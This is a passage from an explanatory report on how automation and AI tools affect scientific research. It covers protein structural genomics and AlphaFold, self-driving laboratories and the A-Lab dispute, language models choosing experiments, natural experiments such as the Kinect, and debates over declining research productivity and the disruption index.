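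The pace could also fall once the current models have solved the problems within their reach, as in the apple-picking model. Some of those problems come from people who publish half-finished ideas, as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did. Tao warned in September, in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), that mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions if even a rumour can prompt a huge AI effort on a problem before they have had time to develop their ideas.

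## Protein structures and robotic laboratories

A computer can check a proof by itself, but biologists have to make a protein before they can measure its shape. Since 2000 they have automated much of this work. Critics said biologists learned little from most of the new shapes, but the shapes later helped train AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes.

### From a gene to a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Most of the known shapes come from x-ray crystallography:

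1. Biologists put the protein's gene into bacteria, which make the protein.
2. They break the bacteria open and purify the protein.
3. They mix it with hundreds of different solutions, hoping that in one of them the molecules will line up into a crystal.
4. They place the crystal in a strong x-ray beam, which it scatters into a pattern of spots.
5. A computer works back from the spots to the positions of the atoms. The detector records how bright each spot is but not where the peaks of the wave fell, so the computer needs extra information, such as the structure of a similar protein.

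Proteins drop out at every step. *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets* gives the record of a centre in Seattle:

| Stage reached | Proteins | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gene copied into bacteria | 4,178 | |
| Soluble protein made | 2,376 | 57% |
| Protein purified | 1,483 | 62% |
| Usable crystals grown | 726 | 49% |
| X-ray structure solved | 226 | 31% |

Only about 5 percent completed every step, though some of the others may still have been in progress. Robots can attempt each step more often, but they usually can't dissolve a protein that technicians can't.

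### The Protein Structure Initiative

By the late 1990s, DNA sequencing was revealing new proteins much faster than crystallographers could solve their structures. The US government started the Protein Structure Initiative in 2000 to close the gap. Its centres would sort proteins into families with similar sequences and solve one structure per family. Computers would then use that structure to model the rest of the family, a method called homology modelling. Early planners in the field estimated that about 16,000 well-chosen structures would cover 90 percent of all proteins.

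The centres automated nearly every step from gene to structure for proteins that were easy to work with. Robots copied genes, purified proteins and set up crystallisation trials, and at the x-ray source they mounted and centred the crystals. *The JCSG high-throughput structural biology pipeline* (Elsliger, Deacon and colleagues, 2010) reports that one centre raised its output from 100 structures a year to more than 200. Software screened out unpromising proteins beforehand, and the staff made small test batches of several versions of each remaining protein. By the time the programme ended in 2015, its centres had solved more than 9,400 structures, according to *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021).

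In 2007 the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which funded the programme, asked a panel of scientists to assess it. The *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel* puts the budget for the first two phases, up to 2010, at $765 million and the cost of a structure at nearly $100,000. Dividing the whole budget by the roughly 4,800 structures solved by 2010 gives about $160,000 each, but the money also paid for new methods that other laboratories adopted.

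The panel praised the automation but criticised the goal. By its measure, 71 percent of the structures from the four large centres were novel, compared with 16 percent of those from elsewhere. But known proteins fell into about 300,000 clusters, of which roughly 10,000 had a member with a known structure. The programme had supplied structures for about 15 percent of those 10,000 clusters, or about half a percent of the total, and sequencing kept adding new clusters.

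The panel also found that most of the structures told biologists little about what the proteins do. Proteins usually work by binding other proteins or small molecules, or by changing shape, but the centres mostly solved the structures of single proteins. They favoured proteins that were easy to crystallise and had little incentive to follow up the interesting ones. Most biologists did not know the structures existed.

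Gregory Petsko, a crystallographer at Brandeis University, was harsher. In *An idea whose time has gone* (2007), he wrote that solving structures without studying what the proteins do had "no more intellectual content than does assembling a car". He also argued that solving the structure was rarely the slow step in a good project, because the bottlenecks were usually biochemical. He gave the example of the leukaemia drug Gleevec, which binds to the closed form of its target protein. While chemists were developing the drug, they had only the structure of the open form.

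Jeremy Berg, then the director of NIGMS, replied that experiments had established a function for about 35 percent of the structures and that computer analysis had assigned one to another 45 percent. He also pointed out that most new protein families were tiny, so covering the large ones was still worthwhile. A geneticist can use even a rough model to see where in a protein a mutation lies.

The third phase, from 2010, concentrated on proteins that biologists had asked for. DePietro, Julfayev and McLaughlin (2013) report in *Quantification of the impact of PSI:Biology* that more was known about the functions of these structures than about those from the first two phases. Budgets were tight by 2013, and that September NIGMS announced that it would wind the programme down. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* quotes one centre's leader, who was disappointed to lose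 the funding just as the new phase was becoming productive.

Japan's Protein 3000 project aimed for 3,000 structures in five years and produced 3,199, according to *The evolution of structural genomics*. The structures covered 1,192 new families, twice as many as the American programme by the same measure. But many were "domains of unknown function", and the project drew criticism as the most expensive life sciences project the Japanese government had ever funded.

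### How the stored structures led to AlphaFold

Crystallographers have deposited their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. By 2022 it held nearly 200,000 structures from more than 60,000 contributors, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, a paper about the archive's European branch, estimates that repeating all the experiments would cost about $19 billion.

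Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on this archive by having it predict protein structures that were already known and automatically adjusting it to reduce its errors. The program takes a protein's sequence and searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch when the protein folds. AlphaFold thus depended on cheap DNA sequencing as well as on crystallography.

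DeepMind also needed a fair test, and a contest held every two years since 1994 provided one. Entrants predicted protein structures that nobody had yet published. For several years the Protein Structure Initiative had supplied most of the test cases, partly because its centres could promise a structure during the few months of the contest. In 2020 AlphaFold won by a wide margin, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as structures found by experiment. According to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*, AlphaFold's public database grew from about 300,000 predicted structures in 2021 to more than 214 million, which is over a thousand for every structure in the archive.

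Michalska and Joachimiak, who worked at one of the Protein Structure Initiative's centres, present AlphaFold's success as a step towards the programme's original goal of good models for all proteins. That was the goal, but the programme's planners expected to reach it by homology modelling. The panel had seen no compelling evidence that more structures would make those models much more accurate, and it may have been right about that method. It could not have known that a different method would make much better use of the same data.

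It is hard to estimate how much the initiative contributed to AlphaFold. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* reports that scientists had solved at least 180,000 structures by 2021. Only about 5 percent of these came from the initiative, and most came from ordinary laboratories studying proteins that interested them. The initiative's structures were more varied than the rest, which probably made them more useful for training, but nobody seems to have measured how much worse AlphaFold would be without them.

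### AlphaFold's effect on laboratories

Early evidence suggests that crystallographers are doing more experiments even though a computer can now predict protein structures. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold deposited over 40 percent more new experimental structures than others in related fields, according to results that Google DeepMind publicised in 2025. AlphaFold could plausibly explain the difference, because a predicted structure can supply the information missing from the x-ray spots. But the researchers chose for themselves whether to use AlphaFold, and early adopters may be more productive anyway.

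AlphaFold is weakest where it has the least data to learn from. *A practical guide to FAIR data management* gives the examples of proteins without known relatives, and antibodies, which vary too much. Petsko's point about Gleevec, that a chemist can have an accurate structure of the wrong form of a protein, still applies. A structure also helps mainly with the early chemistry of a drug, while most of the cost comes from failures and clinical trials.

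### One loop of a self-driving laboratory

The crystallographers' robots carried out a fixed series of steps. In a *self-driving laboratory*, software also uses each result to choose the next experiment.

Suppose the enzyme laboratory wants to know the acidity and temperature at which its enzyme removes the most grease. After ten tests, the loop runs as follows:

1. **Model.** The software fits a surface to the ten results. For every untested setting, it gives a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty. Setting A, close to earlier tests, gets 70 ± 2. Setting B, far from any of them, gets 64 ± 10.
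2. **Choice.** A common rule is to add the uncertainty to the prediction and pick the highest total. A gets 72 and B gets 74, so the software picks B.
3. **Experiment.** A robot mixes the solution and heats it.
4. **Measurement.** A detector gives a score of 58.
5. **Update.** The software refits the surface. The predictions around B fall, the uncertainty there shrinks, and A becomes the next choice.

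Adding the uncertainty makes the software explore. If it always picked the highest prediction, it would keep testing settings close to A and might never find a better region.

*The Automation of Science* (2009), by Ross King and his colleagues, describes a robot scientist called Adam that tested explanations rather than experimental settings. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions but not which genes encode the enzymes responsible. Adam used a model of yeast metabolism and the genes of other species to propose candidate genes. It then grew yeast strains that each lacked one candidate, with and without added nutrients, and compared their growth. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12. King's team confirmed some results by hand, including three genes for one enzyme. People had built the metabolic model and chosen the kind of question,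 so Adam automated the judgment only within a narrow problem.

### Measuring the acceleration

Researchers usually measure the benefit of choosing experiments by software like this:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the software needs

If random testing takes 60 experiments to find a good setting and a self-driving lab's software takes 10 to reach the same result, the software speeds up the search by a factor of 6. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a median factor of 6 across published studies. The factor tended to be higher when there were more settings to vary, because random testing does badly when there are many possible combinations.

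A factor of 6 doesn't mean that science goes six times as fast. The comparison is usually with random or evenly spaced tests, and an experienced chemist would often do better. The factor is also based on the number of experiments rather than days, so it leaves out the time saved by a robot that works faster than a person, as well as the time spent building the laboratory and choosing the problem. If experiments take up half of a project's time and the laboratory needs a sixth as many, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.7.

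### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders of the kind used in batteries. Its software proposes recipes for compounds that computers predict to be stable, basing them on published recipes. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, and other software identifies the product from its x-ray pattern. If the product is the wrong material, the system tries a different recipe.

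Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *Nature* that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. It had tested 355 recipes, of which 37 percent worked. Recipes based on the literature had produced 35 of the 41 compounds, so the learning loop had added only six.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues (2024) examined the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The most common problem was disorder, in which different metals occupy the same set of positions at random. A predicted compound might have two metals that alternate regularly, but if chemists already know a material with the same metals arranged at random, making that material again is not a discovery. The two versions give similar x-ray patterns, and often only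 a few extra peaks show that the metals alternate. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered materials, and found that the software had fitted some x-ray patterns badly.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, acknowledged that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robots, which did run for 17 days and make powders, but a weaker defence of the claim to have discovered something new, because that claim depended on identifying the powders correctly. The laboratory had increased the throughput of synthesis without a reliable way to check what it had made.

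The Protein Data Bank contains mistakes too, but crystallographers have better ways to find them. Michalska and Joachimiak describe how committees set standards for deposited structures, which funders and journals adopted. Depositors also submit the measurements behind a structure, so others can rebuild it with better software. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* recommends rebuilding even old entries, since repeating the experiments would cost billions. DeepMind could therefore train a program on structures that thousands of outside researchers had measured. A program trained on the A-Lab's original labels would have learned to repeat the lab's mistakes. However, the A-Lab team published its x-ray patterns, which allowed the critics to check the labels.

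### Language models that choose experiments

Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-AutoSciLab* that self-driving laboratories still need people to propose explanations to test. Researchers are now trying to get language models to do this instead.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, which Ginkgo's robots tested over six rounds. The protein cost 40 percent less to make than with the best earlier method. The companies had tested only one protein, and the goal was easy to score, which suits an automated search. They also sell the model and the laboratory service.

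Finding out how something works is harder to score, and most tests of this ability use simulations. Kabra and colleagues had language models propose several explanations and then choose the experiment for which the explanations' predictions differed most. Their system needed one-fifth to one-half as many experiments as the best competing methods. But it found the exact law in only 35 percent of 57 simulated enzyme problems and the complete network in 31 percent of 45 problems about how genes control one another.

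The same strategy can also lead a model away from a discovery. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, hid a narrow peak in an otherwise smooth curve and gave two models four starting measurements that missed it. Each model could then take 24 more measurements, in 12 rounds of two. The peak covered 7 percent of the range, so 24 random measurements would hit it at least once in 1 − 0.93²⁴, or 82 percent, of trials.

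| Method | Trials that hit the peak, out of 32 | Trials that found the right equation |
|---|---|---|
| Always test the middle of the widest gap | 32 | Not applicable |
| Random testing | About 26 expected | Not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 | 0 |

The models had fitted smooth curves to the first few points. These curves agreed across the gap where the peak was and differed slightly at one end, so GPT-6.1-Sol kept measuring at that end. Testing where explanations disagree works well if one of them is roughly right, but here all the curves missed the peak. Both models also tended to measure at whole numbers, and Claude never hit a peak that lay between two whole numbers.

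Cang didn't let the models run code, and a person could easily give them a rule to fill the gaps first. Fitting the data was the smaller problem. In a larger set of trials, Claude found the right equation whenever it measured the peak in at least three places.

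## Natural experiments with cheaper research tools

A laboratory that buys a robot and then publishes more papers might have published more anyway, for example because the grant that paid for the robot also paid for two more scientists. The same may be true of crystallographers who chose to use AlphaFold. Trends across whole fields are no easier to interpret, because new tools often spread when a field is already attracting money and people.

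Economists therefore look for cases in which a tool suddenly became cheaper for reasons unrelated to how the research was going. They compare researchers who could benefit with similar researchers who could not. They call this a natural experiment because people end up in the two groups by accident, roughly as if an experimenter had assigned them.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a robot manufacturer goes bankrupt and sells its stock cheaply to laboratories in its own city. These invented figures show the average number of papers per laboratory each year:

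| | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories in the city | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Similar laboratories elsewhere | 10 | 12 | +2 |

Anyone who looked only at the city would credit the robots with five extra papers. But the other laboratories gained two without any robots, perhaps because funding rose everywhere. The estimate is therefore

effect = (15 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 3 papers a year

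which is 25 percent more than the 12 papers the city's laboratories would otherwise have published. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The comparison assumes that without the sale the city's laboratories would also have gained two papers. Nobody can observe that, but economists can check whether the two groups' paper counts rose and fell together in earlier years. This check can't rule out the effect of another change in the city at the same time, such as the opening of a new research institute.

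### Microsoft's Kinect

In November 2010 Microsoft began selling the Kinect, a $150 device that let people control video games by moving their bodies. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) used the Kinect's launch to study what happens when a machine takes over part of a researcher's job.

Before the Kinect, engineers who wanted a computer to track movement in three dimensions either filmed with ordinary cameras and wrote software to work out the depth, or paid $10,000 to $20,000 for an early three-dimensional camera. These cameras had low resolution and performed poorly when the lighting changed, so engineers still had to write a lot of code to clean up the images. The Kinect did most of this work automatically, so a novice could use its output without specialist programming, although it worked poorly in bright sunlight.

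Microsoft had not meant the Kinect for research and at first tried to stop people from connecting it to anything but its own game console. An electronics company offered a prize for software that would connect it to other devices, and doubled the prize to $2,000 after Microsoft objected. A Spanish student who didn't own the console won it a week after the Kinect's launch. Researchers could not have planned their work around this because it came as a surprise.

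Furman and Teodoridis used a large database of papers in computer science and electrical engineering to compare the four years before the launch with the four years after. They studied specialists, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and newcomers, who were already publishing on other subjects and first published on motion sensing afterwards. They compared each group with researchers who had similar records of papers, citations, co-authors and topics.

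The specialists went from 1.18 papers a year to 1.25, while their comparison group slipped from 1.21 to 1.15. The newcomers went from 1.07 to 1.68, and their comparison group from 1.09 to 1.02. After adjusting for career length and general trends, Furman and Teodoridis arrived at these gains relative to the comparison groups:

| | Specialists | Newcomers | Newcomers, leaving out motion sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
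| Papers | 9% | 65% | 36% |
| Papers weighted by citations | 9% | 71% | 39% |
| Different topics covered in a year | 5% | 43% | 21% |
| New co-authors | 5% | 59% | 30% |

The 9 percent gain in specialists' output is small for a device that did so much of their programming. By Amdahl's law, removing about 8 percent of their work would have had the same effect. However, motion sensing was only part of what many of them did, and some may have used the time they saved to attempt harder problems, which would not show up in the number of papers.

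Both groups also moved into new subjects. One specialist adapted computer vision to diagnose malaria and identify tumours, and a newcomer who had worked on sound waves began using sound and video together to detect seizures in infants. But much of this variety may come from writing more papers, since people who write more usually cover more topics, and in both groups the number of topics grew by less than the number of papers.

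There is little sign that the average paper became weaker or more influential, because papers and citation-weighted papers rose by similar amounts. Furman and Teodoridis counted citations only up to 2014, so the later papers had very little time to be cited.

The large gain for newcomers is also less certain than it looks, because Furman and Teodoridis identified them by what they did after the launch. If the Kinect had no effect and every paper had a 5 percent chance of being about motion sensing, a researcher who wrote two papers after the launch would have about a 10 percent chance of counting as a newcomer, and one who wrote ten would have about a 40 percent chance. The newcomers would therefore look unusually productive. Furman and Teodoridis take the 36 percent rise on other topics as evidence that the tool helped newcomers in all their work, but this selection would also produce such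 a rise.

This problem doesn't affect the figure for specialists, because they had qualified before the launch. The main analysis leaves out anyone who stopped publishing altogether, so it might miss specialists whom the Kinect had made redundant, but Furman and Teodoridis report that the results held when they included everyone.

Other evidence also suggests the Kinect drew in new people. Among authors appearing in the database for the first time, the share with a paper on motion sensing rose from 1 percent in 2010 to 2.5 percent in 2014. That figure has no comparison group, and the heavy publicity around the Kinect may have attracted some of these authors.

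Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that after the same event, research teams had less need for a specialist in motion sensing because the device could do part of that person's job. They brought in specialists from other areas instead, often through generalists whose broad knowledge let them connect the two fields. This is consistent with the specialists' 9 percent gain, because a specialist whom other teams no longer need can still write more papers on something else.

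Furman and Teodoridis could not fully separate the effect of automation from that of the low price. They think automation mattered more, partly because the number of highly cited papers on motion sensing rose at rich universities as well as poorer ones. But some newcomers who were merely curious may have tried motion sensing only because the equipment cost $150 rather than $10,000.

### Engineered mice and shared biological materials

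The chemical company DuPont controlled two kinds of engineered mice: Cre-lox mice, in which biologists can switch off a gene in chosen tissues, and Onco mice, which are prone to cancer. DuPont had heavily restricted how academics could use them, but in 1998 and 1999 it reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that made both much easier to obtain.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research using these mice with research using knock-out mice, in which a gene is disabled throughout the body. Knock-out mice were more common, and according to the American Economic Association's summary, the agreements did not make them easier to get. The study started from the papers that first described each mouse and followed the later research that cited them.

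According to Furman and Teodoridis, citations of research on the newly accessible mice rose by 22 to 43 percent. Murray and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study that the increase came largely from a wider range of research. Later papers on a given mouse usually cover similar topics to earlier ones, so they introduce fewer and fewer new keywords. But the association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* shows that new keywords multiplied in papers citing Cre-lox and Onco mice after the agreements.

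New researchers also began using the mice, so newcomers benefited, as they may have with the Kinect. Murray and colleagues found no decline in the creation of new mice, although making them so easy for others to use might have discouraged biologists from creating more.

Furman and Stern (2011) studied biological resource centres, which store cells and microbes, check their identity and supply copies to other laboratories. Some collections moved into a centre years after scientists had first published on them. Furman and Stern compared citations to those publications before and after the move with citations to similar papers whose materials had not moved. Furman and Teodoridis put the resulting increase in research referring to the materials at 50 to 125 percent. That is larger than the effect for mice, perhaps because centres also give biologists some assurance that the cells are the right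 ones.

Neither range shows how much more research biologists did in total. A biologist who switches from a knock-out mouse to a Cre-lox mouse adds a paper to one count and removes one from the other without doing more research. The switch may still be worthwhile, because the new mouse can answer questions the old one couldn't. The keywords suggest that biologists did ask different questions, but a new keyword doesn't show whether a paper is important.

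### The disowned study of AI in a materials laboratory

For about six months, economists seemed to have a much more direct test of AI in research. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper about a large American company that he did not name. He wrote that the company had given more than 1,000 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, with teams receiving it at different times in random order. This would have been better than a natural experiment, because chance alone would have decided who got the tool first.

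The scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed more patents. The gains went mostly to those who were already the most productive, whose output nearly doubled, while the bottom third gained little. Toner-Rodgers attributed the difference to judgment, writing that the best scientists could tell which of the AI's suggestions were promising, while the others wasted time testing false positives.

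The paper attracted wide attention, and the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it. Then a computer scientist with experience in materials research questioned it, and the two economists took his concerns to the university. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that student privacy rules prevented it from publishing its review.

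The 44 percent figure and the finding that the best scientists gained most are therefore unusable, as is any argument or forecast that relies on them. The discredited data are not evidence for the opposite conclusions either. The finding about the best scientists fitted the idea that judgment becomes more valuable when candidates become easy to generate, which may be one reason people believed it so readily. That idea may still be right. The arithmetic of imperfect tests and the A-Lab's trouble identifying its own powders both support it, but nobody has confirmed it by comparing scientists with good and poor judgment before and after they got such a tool.

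Outsiders could do little to check the paper because the company was anonymous and its records were private. Furman and Teodoridis counted published papers, so anyone with access to the same database can repeat the count.

### Limits of the evidence

The tools in these studies fell in price much less than some in earlier cases. The Kinect cost roughly a hundredth as much as the cameras it replaced, while the cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 180,000-fold. Mice and stored cells mainly became easier for biologists to get. Each tool also affected only one part of the work. A researcher's gain could be much larger than 9 percent if writing code, running experiments and analyzing results all became cheap together, because Amdahl's law allows larger gains when few slow steps remain.

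The studies cover short periods too. Four years is enough time for an engineer to buy a Kinect and publish several papers, but not for a geneticist's discovery to become a drug. A short study can also overstate a tool's value if researchers quickly use up the easy projects the tool makes possible.

Paper counts are a poor measure of value. Many of the Protein Structure Initiative's structures would have looked nearly useless by that standard before they helped train AlphaFold.

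A comparison between groups also cannot show whether a field as a whole produced more. If journals and conferences accept a fixed number of papers, researchers with a new tool may publish more partly by crowding out researchers without it. Suppose the robots in the invented example raised output in the city by one and a half papers per laboratory and lowered it elsewhere by the same amount. The estimated effect would still be three papers per laboratory, but if the two groups had the same number of laboratories, total output would not have changed.

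## Rising scientific output and falling research productivity

Totals for a whole science or country avoid that problem because they include the researchers who lose out as well as those who gain. Far more papers are published each year than in the past, and US spending on research and other creative work was enough to hire 23 times as many researchers in the 2000s as in the 1930s. Several measures suggest that each researcher now achieves less, but critics dispute nearly all of them.

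### Growth per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use the demanding measure of research productivity described earlier, percentage growth per researcher. Rearranged, it gives:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. That is steady growth of about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. To estimate the number of researchers, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers and divided it by the pay of a typical skilled worker. The result rose 18-fold. Counting the 1971 workforce as 1 gives:

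- 1971: 35 percent = 35 × 1
- 2014: 35 percent = 1.9 × 18

So the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up the same rate of growth. The exact multiple depends on which companies' research counts. An earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), gives falls in productivity of between 8-fold and 26-fold under other reasonable definitions. It also has these figures for crops, medicine and the US economy:

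| | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| Corn, with research on pests and weeds | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | Fell 12-fold |
| Cotton, with research on pests and weeds | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold |
| Cancer, counting all papers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | Fell 1.2-fold |
| Cancer, counting clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | Fell 5-fold |
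| Heart disease, counting clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | Fell 25-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | Fell 41-fold |

For crops, Bloom and colleagues measure growth in the harvest per acre, which rose by about 1.5 percent a year. For the economy, they measure growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain. For diseases, they measure years of life saved by falling death rates, and they count publications because spending on each disease is hard to find. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. Before that decline, productivity in cancer research had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s.

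### What counts as an idea, and as effort

As Agrawal and colleagues noted, chip research looks less productive when economists measure percentage growth but more productive when they count ideas. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, estimated the second measure by treating each fixed number of extra transistors as an idea. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, while the number of researchers had grown 18-fold, so research productivity by this measure had risen about 64,000-fold.

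For medicine, Bloom and colleagues do count fixed amounts, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that if economists choose the unit to match the historical trend, output will look roughly constant in every field, and productivity will seem to fall wherever the number of researchers has grown. In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They say their claim is about exponential growth, which has raised living standards for more than a century. That claim is well supported but narrower than the title of their paper suggests.

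Guzey and colleagues also doubt the estimate of research effort, which divides spending by pay, because this method works only if pay reflects ability. Suppose ten brilliant chip designers leave for a software company, and the chip company replaces them with 1,000 ordinary engineers on a fifth of the salary. Its spending rises 20-fold, so if progress continues at the same rate, research productivity seems to have fallen to a twentieth, even though the problems are no harder. Pay seems to be a poor guide to ability. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for men with degrees. But nobody has good figures for how much talent the chip industry lost, so the loss may explain a large part of the 18-fold rise in estimated research effort or very little of it.

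Growth can also slow for reasons outside research. The magazine Asterisk gives the example of farmers who don't buy a better seed, perhaps because they have never heard of it, so the harvest stays the same even though the researchers succeeded. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts patents, using records of US companies from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. At the start of the period, a company that spent 10 percent more on research typically obtained 2.6 percent more patents. By 2016, the same increase in spending typically brought 4.8 percent more. Patents were also associated with about as much growth in sales per worker as before, but companies grew less for other reasons.

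Many ideas never become patents. Among the most influential patents, manufacturers' share fell from 73 to 12 percent, while the share from companies in information, management and professional services reached 66 percent. New fields may therefore have made ideas easier to find overall, even as ideas became harder to find in older fields such as corn breeding. Within manufacturing, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) presents evidence that research became more profitable between 1976 and 2018, but that rivals' inventions made each new one obsolete sooner. A company can gain a lot by replacing a competitor's product, while the economy gains only the new product's improvement over the old one.

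This disagreement affects what people should expect from AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a large supply of AI researchers is what the economy needs. If the main obstacles instead lie between the laboratory and the market, more researchers will help much less.

### The disruption index

Sociologists of science have looked for a slowdown in citations as well. The disruption index is based on the idea that when a paper replaces earlier work, later researchers stop citing that earlier work. It sorts later papers into three groups:

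disruption index = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its sources, b is the number that cite both the new paper and at least one of its sources, and c is the number that cite at least one of the sources but not the new paper. The index runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a biologist publishes a paper on a new enzyme and lists two earlier papers as sources. In the next five years, five papers cite only the new one, two cite it together with a source, and three cite only the sources. The index is (5 − 2) / 10, or 0.3.

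An important paper can have a low score. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons led to a Nobel Prize but scores −0.22, because physicists who used it kept citing the theorems behind it. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which also led to a Nobel Prize, scores 0.62 because it replaced earlier proposals.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated an index of disruptiveness for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. The average for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average for patents on drugs and medical technology fell from 0.38 to 0.03 between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed almost the same while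 the total grew, so their share shrank. Michael Park told AFP (2023) that humans were not becoming less innovative, and cited mRNA vaccines as a recent breakthrough.

Park and colleagues also found that, in titles, verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance", and the proportion of distinct words fell by more than three quarters. The change in verbs is suggestive, but the fall in distinct words is weaker evidence, because the proportion tends to fall as the number of titles grows, just as a long book repeats more of its words than a short one.

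### Missing references and longer reference lists

If the database has lost the enzyme paper's two references, no later paper can appear to cite them, so b and c are both zero. All seven papers that cite the enzyme paper then fall into group a, and the index rises from 0.3 to 7/7, or 1, the highest possible score.

Holst and colleagues argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that database entries without references produced the reported decline. These entries are more common among older papers, and most of the original papers do contain references that the database failed to record. As record-keeping improved, fewer papers received a false score of 1, and the average fell. They also report that the decline appears even when a computer shuffles the citations at random, as long as it leaves these entries unchanged.

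In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argue separately that the index is biased because scientists now list more references than they used to. If the enzyme paper had listed 20 more sources, and 20 other papers had cited those sources but not the enzyme paper, the index would be (5 − 2) / 30, or 0.1 instead of 0.3, even though the enzyme would be just as new. Petersen and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the index to compare different periods. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), Petersen estimates that after adjustment disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015.

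In their original paper, Park and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for changes in citation habits. They replied to Holst and colleagues in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), arguing that the decline remains statistically clear and large enough to matter when they allow for entries without references. But those entries have a large effect on the results. In one of their regressions, papers without recorded references score 0.69 higher than others, and the adjusted average for 1969 is only about 0.013 below that for 1945. The unadjusted fall over those years was probably at least ten times as large, because the unadjusted averages fell by 0.36 or more by 2010, with the fastest decline in the early decades.

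Science may therefore have become slightly less disruptive, but the reported drop of more than 90 percent is not a believable measure of that change.

### Entrenched papers in large fields

New papers may also have trouble getting noticed. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. As a field publishes more papers each year, a larger share of its citations goes to papers that are already highly cited. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields.

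Chu and Evans suggest that scientists who face too many papers rely on well-known ones. Researchers then have to relate a new idea to a familiar one to get it published and read, and few people take the time to consider an idea that doesn't fit. If this is right, a tool that doubles the number of papers could slow the turnover of ideas even if every paper is as good as before. The evidence for that is indirect, however. Fields usually get older as they grow, and researchers in an old field may keep citing the same papers because those papers are correct.

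### AI's effect on the number and range of papers

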